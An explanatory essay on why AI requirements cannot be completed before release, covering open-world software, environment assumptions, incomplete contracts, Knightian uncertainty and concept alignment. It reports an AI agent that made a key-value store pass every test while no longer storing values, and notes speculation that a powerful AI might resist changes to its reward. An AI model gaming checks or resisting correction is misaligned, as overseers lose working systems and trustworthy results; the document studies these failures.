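# AI in open-ended settings: requirements that cannot be fixed in advance, and the gap between human intent and machine behaviour

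## What does it mean to deploy a system whose requirements cannot be fixed in advance?

Engineers usually build a system to meet a list of requirements covering what it must do, how well and in what surroundings. A growing number of AI systems go into use without a complete list. A driverless car shares the road with people who can behave in more ways than its makers can list, and a software assistant with access to its owner's email and bank account takes on whatever errand the owner types. Software engineers call a setting an *open world* when its relevant situations, objects and demands keep changing and nobody can list them all in advance. Anyone who releases a system into an open world has to decide how far to trust it in situations that neither its makers nor its users have thought of.

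The vocabulary for this problem comes mostly from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. The field predates the current generation of AI, and its basic distinctions are still useful, though one of them fits learned behaviour poorly.

### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

A *requirement* is a condition that people want to hold in the world once the system is in use. *Functional* requirements state what a system must do. *Non-functional* requirements state how well, or within what limits, it must do it, and cover matters such as speed, safety, privacy and cost. For a car, braking for pedestrians is a functional requirement and braking smoothly is a non-functional one. Non-functional requirements are often numerical. In Ghezzi (2013), *Surviving in a world of change*, for example, an online shop must keep the chance of an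 express-shipping failure for a returning customer below 3.5 per cent. The distinction is not sharp. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, counted response times and precisely stated safety properties as functional, and suspected that others left them out only because they are hard to formalise.

Jackson's more lasting point is that requirements are conditions on the machine's surroundings. Someone who orders a lift wants the car to arrive at the right floor and does not care about the state of the control computer. But the computer can only read sensors and switch a motor. Whether this brings the car to the floor depends on facts about motors, shafts and winding gear that the programmer has to take as given. Jackson and Pamela Zave built a framework for the whole field on this observation in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave has since said that, for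 requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing—it is the only thing".

The framework has three elements. R stands for the requirements. S is the *specification*: what the system itself must do, stated in terms of the signals that pass between it and its surroundings. D, for "domain", is the set of *environment assumptions*, which are what the designers take to be true of the world in which the system will run. The three belong together in one relation:

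D, S ⊨ R

This means that in every situation where the assumptions hold and the system behaves as specified, the requirements hold too. The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, so R has to follow from D and S alone. If an engineer needs another fact about the world to reach R, D is missing an assumption.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of automated braking at a pedestrian crossing. The requirement is that people can cross safely. A learned detector looks for pedestrians in camera images, and a conventional controller applies the brakes when the detector reports one within a set distance. The specification is that the detector reports every pedestrian the camera shows and the controller brakes on every such report. The assumptions include that the crossing is visible, and we must add that the brakes can stop the car in the remaining distance.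 If these assumptions hold when a woman steps onto the crossing, the camera shows her, the detector reports her, the controller brakes, and the car stops before it reaches her. In thick fog the camera may not show her, and on ice the car may not stop in time, so it may hit her even though both components behave exactly as specified.

Conventional software can fail in the same way. Kang's *Requirements and Risks* gives a simplified account of the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904. Reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, was supposed to be available if and only if the plane was on the ground. The software enabled it if and only if the wheels were turning, on the assumption that wheels turn exactly when a plane is on the ground. That assumption was false on the day of the crash, when the runway was wet and the wheels did not turn. The software met its specification and overrode the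 pilot's attempt to engage reverse thrust, and the plane ran off the runway.

### From the closed world to the open one

An argument of this form remains valid as long as D, S and R do not change, and early software engineering assumed they would not. The waterfall model, which Winston Royce proposed in 1970, divided development into stages, with requirements settled before design began. In *Toward Open-World Software*, Baresi, Di Nitto and Ghezzi (2006) identified the premise behind such methods as the *closed-world assumption*, which holds that the boundary between system and environment is known and does not change. Under this assumption, the requirements exist before the project starts, careful analysts can collect all of them, and the software's parts stay the same while it runs.

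Baresi and colleagues thought that the assumption that every requirement can be collected first had proved unrealistic almost at once. It is an "illusion", partly because a system's stakeholders disagree with one another and often do not know beforehand what they expect from it. Programmers had meanwhile learned to allow for changes they could foresee. For example, a program written for a fax machine could accept a later model with a built-in telephone without changes to the code that sent the faxes.

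In 2006 the three were worried about unforeseen changes that occur while software is running. Their example is a person who walks into an unfamiliar room wearing a device that controls vital functions. The device has to discover the components that run the room, obtain readings of its conditions, and pass on what the wearer needs, such as dimmed lights or a particular meal at a particular hour. The room's components have to respond to a situation their developers did not foresee. If neither manufacturer knew of the other's product, neither can have tested the two together.

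Baresi and colleagues argued that developers who cannot foresee every change must still define the boundaries within which a system may alter itself, and that without such boundaries it would soon go out of control. Defining boundaries is easier than listing every requirement, but it still takes a good deal of foresight, since somebody has to know where the boundaries belong.

Change can come from the world, from people's wishes or from the system's own parts. When the world changes, D stops being true, as when traffic patterns shift or a new kind of vehicle appears on the road. Sometimes the system itself causes the change. Jackson warned that a new system can alter human habits in ways that are very hard to predict. When people's wishes change, R goes out of date. This can happen because of a new regulation or because people reorder their existing priorities. *Methodological Considerations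 for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) lists changed priorities among the reasons why running software needs to adapt.

Changes in a system's parts are harder to see from outside. Many applications depend on services that other organisations own, and Baresi and colleagues pointed out that the owners may change these without notice. A developer who builds an assistant on a language model rented from another company is in this position today. Ghezzi later included outside services in the assumptions in D, along with the pattern of customer use, and called D, S ⊨ R the "dependability argument". Changes in R or D are likely to break the argument, and engineers must then revise S until it holds again.

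Some changes involve a quantity that can be identified and estimated beforehand. In Ghezzi's example, the owner of an online shop does not know what share of next month's customers will be returning ones. The share is a known unknown, because the owner knows that it matters, can start from an estimate and can correct it as data come in. Ghezzi's method for quickly rechecking the requirements while the shop is running relies on known unknowns, because the engineer has to mark in advance which quantities may change.

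*Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can attach well-founded probabilities. Sometimes people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. In an open world, the possibilities themselves are often unknown. Chess examples in *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) illustrate the difference. In one, an opponent uses a new opening, which any chess programmer expects to happen sooner or later. In another, captured pieces re-enter the game after a delay, and in a third, all the pieces move forward one square every three turns. It is hard to see what probability a chess programmer could have given to either of the last two. They are *unanticipated situations*, which neither the requirements nor the environment assumptions took into account.

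Testing how a system handles surprises is awkward because whoever writes the test has already anticipated them. SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023, addressed this by having one set of teams invent the novelties and another build the AI systems that would face them. Holder and colleagues regard this separation as essential. It keeps the novelties unknown to the systems' designers, but the tests are still limited to novelties that a person thought of.

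### What machine learning adds

Jackson wanted every specification to reduce to rules of the form "whenever this condition is true, cause this event within this time". The machine had to be able to evaluate the condition entirely from the signals it shares with its surroundings. The braking controller fits this pattern, because the detector's report and the command to the brakes are both signals. The detector itself does not fit, because it receives a grid of pixel values and nobody can write down the condition on those values that amounts to "there is a pedestrian". Developers instead collect example images, label them, and train a model until its outputs match the labels well enough.

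Khlaaf (2023) says in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Part of the specification is therefore implicit in the data. Bennaceur and colleagues call it underspecified. *Underspecification* means that instructions or training data leave several conflicting behaviours equally permissible. Suppose every pedestrian in the training images is an adult in daylight. A detector that responds to people and one that responds to tall upright shapes would score the same on those images, but the second would miss a small child.

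The environment assumptions become implicit too. The choice of training images reflects assumptions about what roads look like, and often nobody has written them down. An engineer who wants to check D, S ⊨ R for the detector has no full statement of S and only a partial statement of D. The engineer can therefore only test on samples. Bennaceur and colleagues do this by searching a driving simulator for scenes in which the car fails to brake, and they acknowledge that the search covers only the scene features somebody has thought to include.

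A learned system can also fail without outward sign. Holder and colleagues describe an image classifier that receives a picture of a disease absent from its training data. Unless its designers have provided for novelty, it labels the picture as one of the diseases it was trained on, and the doctor sees an ordinary diagnosis.

### Misalignment and inability

Written requirements stand in for the *intent* of the responsible people, which includes what they want but have not written down. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the recorded requirements and this intent the *requirement gap*. The difference between the assumed and the actual environment is the *environment gap*, which they call the "model gap". A mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements under its assumptions closes neither gap, because it takes the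 requirements and assumptions as given.

*Misalignment* is behaviour that departs from the intent of the people a system serves or affects. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent whose task was to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values under names and returns them on request. The agent's version ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the pattern's seed and regenerated each value when a test looked it up. The requirements did not include keeping what clients put into the store, and Krentsel and colleagues concede that they had not thought to specify this.

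Inability differs from misalignment. A detector that misses a child because its camera is too coarse fails at what its makers specified and wanted. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether more skill would fix the failure. A more capable detector would find the child, but a more capable agent with the same instructions and tests might just find the shortcut sooner. The answer is not always clear. If the detector misses children because few appeared in its training images, the failure could reasonably be called either a lack of skill or a mismatch between the data and what the developers meant. Misalignment also does not imply ill will. Krentsel and colleagues stress that exploiting a flawed test requires neither deception nor any aim of evading evaluation.

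Khlaaf objects to the way AI researchers use the idea of alignment. She argues that conformity with human intent is one kind of system requirement, whereas safety in the engineering sense means that a system does not harm its surroundings. A system can do exactly what its makers intend and still injure other people, so developers who equate alignment with safety avoid the harder job of preventing harm. This is a strong objection to any definition that considers only the operator's wishes. Including the wishes of the people a system affects answers part of the objection, but those people may want incompatible things, and then no behaviour is aligned with all of them.

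### A circuit, a car and an assistant

How much this matters in practice depends on where the system runs. At one extreme, Krentsel and colleagues use the bounded case of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, each between 0 and 255. If correct sums are all anyone wants from it, the intent fits on one line: for every pair of inputs x and y, output (x + y) mod 256. An engineer can check all 65,536 pairs. Under fixed rules of Boolean logic, both gaps are provably closed, but only for that one property. Someone who also cares about timing, power consumption or heat tolerance has to extend the requirements and the assumptions, and each extension may have gaps of its own.

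Nobody can cover all the inputs a driverless car might receive, so its makers restrict the conditions of use. An *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. The usual definition comes from the engineering standard SAE J3016, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) adds that the conditions may concern the environment, geography, time of day and features of the traffic or road. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. In the terms of D, S ⊨ R, the makers put part of D in writing and vouch for the car only where that part holds. Under safety guidance from the University of York, they must then show that the car drives safely within the conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control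 to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk.

A domain of this sort limits the situations a system will meet, but it cannot rule out unexpected ones, such as a loose horse on a permitted street on a sunny afternoon. Regulators seem to accept this. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their cars perform after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the legal instruments is still pending. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the relevant treaty six months to object, and the draft regulation will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. Level 5, the highest grade of driving automation, has an unlimited domain by definition, as iTeh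 Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* notes, so restricting the domain is no help there.

A general-purpose software agent is already close to that condition. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. *Sapien* (2026) describes the usual construction. A control program gives a language model the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model selects the next tool, such as one that reads an email or makes a bank transfer, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the task complete. Muse, Gemini Spark and the open-source OpenClaw are current examples. Such a system receives much of R only after release, one request at a time and in everyday language, while D includes whatever the user's inbox and accounts contain that day. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes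 that S also be produced after release, with the agent using documents about a particular workplace to turn each ambiguous request into a specification as it arrives.

Khlaaf argued in 2023 that general models lack an operational design domain and have too many possible applications for their risk to be tractable to evaluate. She proposed assessing one intended use at a time, as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. That is feasible for the narrower agents that *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts with general-purpose ones, such as an airline's customer-support agent whose tools do little more than look up tickets and issue refunds. It is much less feasible for a general-purpose assistant, because its makers cannot list its uses and its buyers have not yet thought of most of them.

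## Why can the requirements not be completed before release?

Spending longer on an incomplete list of requirements helps less than one might expect, even when the task looks easy to specify. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write key-value stores from scratch, each tailored to one kind of use. They picked key-value stores partly because correctness is simple to check. Reading a key must return the value that a client last wrote under it. The agents worked from three documents describing the requirements, the hardware and the expected workload.

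One set of documents allowed 8 GB of memory. The first working store used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of testing. The person who wrote the documents had assumed that any reasonable program would leave some memory free. Once the team added a line about headroom, the same agent left about 15 per cent of the memory unused.

A crash reveals an omission at once, but the same experiments also produced the store that regenerated its values instead of keeping them, which was much harder to catch because it passed every test. After about twelve rounds without progress, the store became six times as fast because it kept only a 16-byte seed for each key, which let the entire workload fit in memory. A human reviewer, surprised by the size of the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that should have been looking values up. If the gain had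 been 10 per cent, perhaps nobody would have read the code.

Krentsel and colleagues find both a requirement gap and an environment gap in this case. The requirement to store values was missing, and the tests assumed predictable data, which real clients do not supply. Fixing one gap would not fix the other. Unpredictable test values would have made this particular shortcut fail, but the requirements would still not have mentioned storage. If the storage requirement had been added and the test data left unchanged, the tests would still have accepted a store that violated the requirement.

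### Why nobody can certify that the gaps are closed

A third gap, the *evaluation gap*, occurs when a program passes its tests but breaks a written requirement under conditions the written assumptions cover. A mathematical proof can close this gap because it covers every case the assumptions allow, but it leaves the other two gaps open.

Certifying that the requirement gap is closed would mean showing that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept in every situation that matters. Krentsel and colleagues give several reasons why asking those people to judge every possible run of the program would fail, though it is possible in principle. People find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state the rule behind their judgement, and they rarely mention what seems obvious until something violates it. They also learn what they want as they go. For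 example, a manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure one. Finally, listing every possible run would require a complete description of the world in which the program runs, so the environment gap would have to be closed first.

A model trained on people's past verdicts could be used to judge the remaining cases, but it would be underspecified too. Many such models would match all the recorded verdicts but give different verdicts on new cases, and nobody could tell from the records which model is right.

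It is hard to certify that the environment gap is closed because engineers cannot tell from a set of assumptions whether any are missing. They can add detail to a simulator, but then they have to check whether the more detailed simulator matches the world. They can also test in the world itself, but large outages and security breaches are too costly or dangerous to stage at will, and engineers cannot test under conditions that do not exist yet.

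John McCarthy described a version of this difficulty in his 1977 lecture *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. He considered what a program would need to know to cross a river by boat. The simple rule is that people who get into a boat and propel it to the other shore will arrive there, but this is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. Someone can add those exceptions to the rule, but a critic can always think of another. McCarthy's example was a passing hawk that drops dung onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. The difficulty of stating every condition on which an action's success depends is called the *qualification problem*.

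McCarthy wanted to be able to say that the boat can be used "unless something prevents it". His proposed method, *circumscription*, lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those it can derive from what it knows. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) records that he presented circumscription as his solution in 1986. The method lets a program act without a complete list of exceptions, but its conclusion is a conjecture that a new fact can overturn.

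These arguments show only that a team cannot certify its requirements as complete. A team might, by skill or luck, have written down everything that will ever matter, but it could not know that it had. The arguments also don't establish how large the remaining gaps are. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that developers should keep narrowing the gaps, and propose a loop that revises requirements and assumptions as evidence comes in from use. They expect more capable agents to handle the common, well-documented omissions, which would leave the rare and local ones, and each of those may take more effort to find than the one before. This is a forecast, and they call for research to measure it.

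### Where a complete list is possible

Closing both gaps for the 8-bit adder requires somebody to declare that correct sums are all that matters, and it requires the rules of Boolean logic to determine everything that can happen. The small number of inputs is convenient but not necessary, since a proof could cover a 64-bit adder, which has far too many input pairs to check one by one.

Some larger tasks come close to having complete requirements. When a computer checks a proof within a formal system of mathematics, nothing outside that system is relevant, so there is practically no environment gap. A requirement gap can still appear if somebody translates an informal conjecture into the wrong formal statement. Chip designers have a precise account of what software can observe of a processor, but it leaves out heat, power consumption and variation between manufactured chips. Programmers who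 speed up an existing program can use the old version as a reference for how the new one should behave, so they do not have to write down every requirement. However, Krentsel and colleagues point out that if no test stores a 4 MB value, nobody has checked that the two versions treat such values the same way. The old version may also contain mistakes.

In each of these cases, people have agreed to ignore everything outside a boundary. That agreement is reasonable for an adder on a designer's screen, but much harder to imagine for an assistant that handles its owner's email, because the owner has not agreed to ignore anything.

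### Gaps in contracts

Economists know this problem from contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would state what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. Real contracts leave some situations out, even when they look complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, for delivery next Tuesday at $200. Neither party means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

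Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such contracts with reward functions. A reward function assigns a score to each action in each situation, and a system trained by reinforcement learning learns to behave in ways that score well. It can be incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract:

- The people drafting a contract fail to think of every circumstance, and so do the people designing a reward.
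- They could think of more, but decide that the extra effort is not worth its cost. Designers economise on engineering in the same way, and so do users who keep their instructions to an agent short.
- Some terms are useless in a contract because no court could verify them at reasonable cost. Similarly, designers may know what they want and have no way to turn it into a reward that a system can learn from. They can reward a driverless car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is difficult to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows.

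The last of these would remain even if designers could foresee everything. A designer may know that considerate driving matters and still be unable to put it into the reward.

Economists have also found that contracting parties sometimes do better to leave a gap they could fill. If they expect to learn more later, they may prefer to renegotiate then, or to let a court with better information supply the missing term. An AI designer likewise has to choose between specifying the reward more fully now and waiting to specify it with better information. Leaving the gap makes sense only if the harm in the meantime is tolerable and someone can still change the terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a human contractor may demand payment for agreeing to new terms. They also raise the more speculative possibility that a powerful AI system might resist changes to its original reward.

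Filling a gap in the requirements can even make matters worse, so a longer list is not always safer. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for work that is easy to measure draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores gets more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. A related study describes a repair shop that encourages its mechanics to recommend unnecessary repairs by paying them for each one they complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of a driverless car may have to reward speed less than they could, so that the weaker and less reliable reward for cooperative driving still has an effect. The problem applies most clearly to quantities that a system tries to maximise, and less to limits that it only has to respect.

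In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) treat the gaps in a language model's objectives as an opportunity to involve the people the model affects. A rule against "harmful bias", for instance, does not specify what counts as harmful or as bias, and the answers depend on context. The proposal is attractive, but it depends on someone actually asking the people affected. Otherwise, the developer will settle the question by default through its training choices.

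The comparison with contracts is imperfect in two ways. First, human contractors have their own interests from the start, whereas designers build an AI system to serve the designers' interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that once a system has learned from a reward that differs from what people value, its aims diverge from theirs anyway. Second, human contracts have the advantage that courts and custom supply many of their missing terms.

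### Could probabilities replace the list?

All this assumes that there are some events designers cannot take into account. But John Kay, in *Radical Uncertainty*, quotes the economist Milton Friedman as rejecting Knight's distinction between risk, which has known or knowable probabilities, and uncertainty, which does not. According to Friedman, we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". If Friedman was right, a designer could account for every event by giving unlikely ones small probabilities, then choose whatever did best on average.

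This view rests on an argument about betting by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose someone will pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it does not. The two tickets cost £1.20 and together pay £1, so the buyer is certain to lose 20 pence. Only people whose choices fit a consistent set of probabilities are safe from such combinations. A rational person therefore acts as if she had such a set, even if she has never thought about the numbers.

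Kay replies that rational people decline most bets, often because whoever offers the bet may know more than they do. They say "I don't know" when asked about something they know nothing about. That policy is sensible for an investor, but a car that meets something strange on the road has to brake, steer or carry on, and each of these is in effect a bet on what the thing is.

Before people can assign probabilities to outcomes, they must know which outcomes are possible. In *Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, Knight (1921) wrote that if a businessman knew the probability of every possible outcome, he could spread his losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, argue that Knight's main point was that the businessman must first know what the possible outcomes are. In cases of uncertainty, Knight wrote,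 "there is no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". An insurer and a homeowner can agree on a price for fire cover because they agree on what it means for a house to burn down, but they could not price cover for an event that neither of them can describe.

LeRoy and Singell read Knight differently in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (1987). They argue that he accepted Friedman's kind of probabilities, and that by "uncertainty" he meant cases where insurance markets collapse because insured people take less care or know more about their own risks than the insurer does. Langlois and Cosgel reply that such markets can fail even when everyone uses the same categories. For example, sellers of used cars know better than buyers which cars are bad, but both agree on what a bad car is.

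Whatever Knight meant, the point about categories is a reply to Friedman, because his claim covers every *conceivable* event and the trouble comes from events that nobody has conceived. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, ask how a caveman, who lacks even the concept of a computer, could estimate the year people would invent the graphics processor. They see the same problem in neural networks, which produce probabilities for any input, although there is no theoretical reason to expect sensible ones when the input is far from anything in the training data.

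The list of requirements stays incomplete even if Friedman is right about rational choice. His defenders can fairly say that a designer may set aside some probability for "something not on my list", and Knight himself allowed for something similar. He thought a businessman could estimate how far to trust his own estimates from how earlier ones had turned out, even if the earlier decisions had little in common. In the same way, a car manufacturer could count how often its cars meet something unplanned, expect roughly that rate to continue, and use it to help decide how much to spend on reserves. Lehman and colleagues give the example of extra fuel, which gives an aircraft more room to cope with the unexpected. But an engineer could not work out from that rate what the car should do when the unplanned thing appears.

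### What people intend in a case nobody considered

If the list of requirements is incomplete, the standard for judging a system's behaviour has to come from intent. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) objects that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that after a bad outcome people can almost always say they did not intend it. If that is enough to make a system misaligned, "misalignment" becomes a label for anything that goes wrong, and no test could show that a system was aligned.

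Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its behaviour would have counted as aligned given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone judging the system only by its consequences would have to call it misaligned. Großmann therefore wants people to settle on the intentions, or some other target, beforehand, and compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time.

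It is hard to accept that only intentions recorded beforehand count, because the key-value store would then have been aligned, since nothing in its requirements told it to keep the values. The law of negligence suggests a milder rule. A court can find a driver negligent for something nobody had specifically told him not to do, if a careful person would have foreseen the danger. The court judges him by what he could have known at the time. Similarly, we can ask what the responsible people would have said before the event if someone had described the behaviour to them. Liu and colleagues would have rejected a store that kept no values, while someone asked about the Transformer in 2000 would probably have approved. Under this rule, the store is misaligned and the Transformer probably is not, and "misaligned" still means something more than "harmful".

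This rule uses one of several meanings of "intent". The word can mean the literal instruction, which anyone can check. But that instruction was incomplete, and following it would oblige the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

Intent can also mean the wider goal behind the instruction. That settles the key-value store case, since people use a store to get back what they put in. It works less well when goals conflict. Krentsel and colleagues ask whether a file that a user deleted should stay deleted after an administrator restores the system from a backup. It should if the user deleted it for privacy, but not if the backup was meant to recover everything. More examples of ordinary deletions would not settle this, so somebody with authority has to choose.

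Or it can mean what the person would have endorsed, which is the milder rule's standard. Liu and colleagues report a second shortcut that shows why the answer may depend on the customer. An agent built an index that used each key directly as a position in memory. The index was very fast because the keys in the test data were whole numbers with almost no gaps between them. With text or widely scattered numbers as keys, the store would have silently returned wrong results. Liu and colleagues count this as a hack. But they add that if a customer's keys really do look like the test data, the right response is to write that into the workload description, which makes the same index a legitimate optimisation, so nobody can tell from the code alone whether it is misaligned.

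It is hard to establish what people would have endorsed. People who know how things turned out are poor judges of what they would have said earlier, so it would be better to ask someone who does not know the outcome. The answer can also depend on when the question is asked, because using a system can change what its users want. Großmann calls this *performative target shift* and gives the example of people who gradually accept more independent action by AI agents because they deal with them every day.

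Sometimes a requirement cannot be written before release because nobody has yet formed the intent behind it. The manager who saw the first four-figure refund may have had no view on large refunds until then. If so, the agent neither followed nor went against the manager's intent, because there was none when it acted. The manager formed one on seeing the refund, and can now write it down as a requirement for the next case.

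## How does what a machine has learned come apart from what people meant?

Even when people know exactly what they want, a learned system may do something else. The concept it learned for a word may differ from what people mean by that word. Several rules may fit its training data equally well, so it may learn the wrong one. It may also have learned to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same failure.

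### Different concepts under one name

An image classifier trained to tell wolves from other animals may not learn the concept of a wolf that people have. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites one that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs, so its labels looked right as long as the wolves stood in snow.

Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. They give the example of young children who watch an adult pour equal amounts of liquid into a tall, thin glass and a short, wide one, and believe that the tall glass holds more. An adult and a child who both want to divide the juice fairly may therefore quarrel over the result because they understand volume differently.

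Using a word correctly does not prove that a speaker has the usual concept. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Similarly, a thousand labelled photographs of wolves in snow show a learner which pictures the label applies to, but not which feature of them it refers to.

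This is a problem for operational design domains, which people define by conditions such as fog, daylight and road layout. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid note that a neural network receives arrays of numbers, and that the conditions in which it works well may not match the human description at all. In one clear photograph, a widely used detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. Ryan and McDermid warn that refining the human description may only produce false confidence. They would rather probe the trained model to find where it works, then add safeguards for the gaps, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

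*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares a classifier's mistakes with a human hierarchy of concepts, in which roses and tulips are flowers and flowers are plants. The method adds up the classifier's confidence at each level. If the classifier divides its confidence between a rose and a tulip, the total for "flower" is high, and a person might make the same mistake. The total for "flower" stays low if the confidence is divided between a poppy and a sweet pepper. Most mistakes of the image classifier they tested did not fit the human hierarchy. It had learned to tell images apart by visual properties such as colour, whereas the hierarchy grouped things by biology and use. The method assumes that the way a model divides its confidence reflects its concepts, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

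A machine may also have concepts for which people have no word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it. In chess, however, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can sometimes learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts.

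Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts. In a first test, they left a language model unchanged and trained only the internal representation of a new word, using examples of what it should mean. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A new word also discourages people from assuming too much. Someone who finds a part of a network that responds to happy and unhappy sentences may call it "sentiment" and forget that it could differ from sentiment in ways nobody has checked.

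They argue that the gap between human and machine concepts should widen rather than close as models get larger, because systems that outperform people must grasp things that people do not. That is convincing for Go and chess at the highest level, but less so for wolves, where a better model could learn what people already know. They concede that existing words might be enough to describe any concept at length, but people would then have to repeat the description every time, as if they had no word for "house".

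### Inferring values with the wrong concepts

Some AI systems learn what people want by watching what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from a person's actions to the rewards that would explain them. The usual version assumes the person sees the situation as it is. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is. An observer who assumes she knows may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

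In the main example, Alice wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice does not realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant, and the observer infers that she likes fast food.

Rane and colleagues turned this into a set of mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some of the solid-looking blocks in the mazes had light-blue squares, called notches, that a simulated walker could pass through. The walkers differed in whether they understood the notches and in which goal they preferred, which gave four kinds, and each kind walked through three mazes.

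The hard case was a walker who preferred pink and did not understand the notches. In one maze she could reach pink without them, and did. In the other two she could not, so she settled for yellow. One program estimated only her preference and confidently concluded that she preferred yellow, because she had gone there two times out of three. A second program estimated her preference and her understanding together. It correctly inferred that she preferred pink, since her ignorance of the notches could explain both trips to yellow.

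In symbols, the first program computed P(R | ζ), the probability of a set of rewards R given the observed path ζ. The second computed P(R, T̃ | ζ), where T̃ is the way the walker believes the maze works. Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much performance an observer can lose by using the true workings T in place of T̃:

loss ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here |R|max is the largest reward at stake, and the last term measures how far the walker's picture of the maze differs from the real one. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with this one's. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. A small misunderstanding can therefore do great damage when later rewards matter nearly as much as immediate ones, although the formula gives only an upper limit on that damage.

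People did well at the same task. Of 100 participants who watched the walkers' paths, 98 or 99 per cent identified the preferred goal in the three easier cases, and 70 per cent did in the hard one. Across the four cases, their answers correlated at 0.970 with the second program's and at 0.757 with the first's. Four cases are too few for a precise comparison, and the 0.757 correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

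A more serious limit is that everyone who succeeded had been given the possible misunderstanding in advance. The researchers told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and built the same possibility into the second program. Rane and colleagues accept that such a simple model would not be enough in real settings, where a person might overlook any of countless features. In an open world, an observer would have to work out which misunderstanding to look for.

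### Two rules that agree until release

Suppose an airline trains a model on 1,000 past refund requests. Its policy is to pay if the airline cancelled the flight, and its staff always followed the policy. The airline had cancelled 400 of the flights, and its computers had put a cancellation code on exactly those 400 bookings. The model can see both facts, so two rules fit the records:

- Rule A pays if the airline cancelled the flight.
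- Rule B pays if the booking has a cancellation code.

Both rules are right in all 1,000 cases. Both would also score 100 per cent on another 200 requests held back for testing, because those come from the same records. Then the airline updates its booking system, and the new version puts the same code on trips that passengers cancel themselves. Of the next 1,000 requests, 400 are for flights the airline cancelled, 100 are for trips passengers cancelled, and 500 have no code. Rule A is still right every time. Rule B wrongly pays the 100 passengers, so its accuracy falls to 90 per cent overall, and to zero on the requests where the rules disagree.

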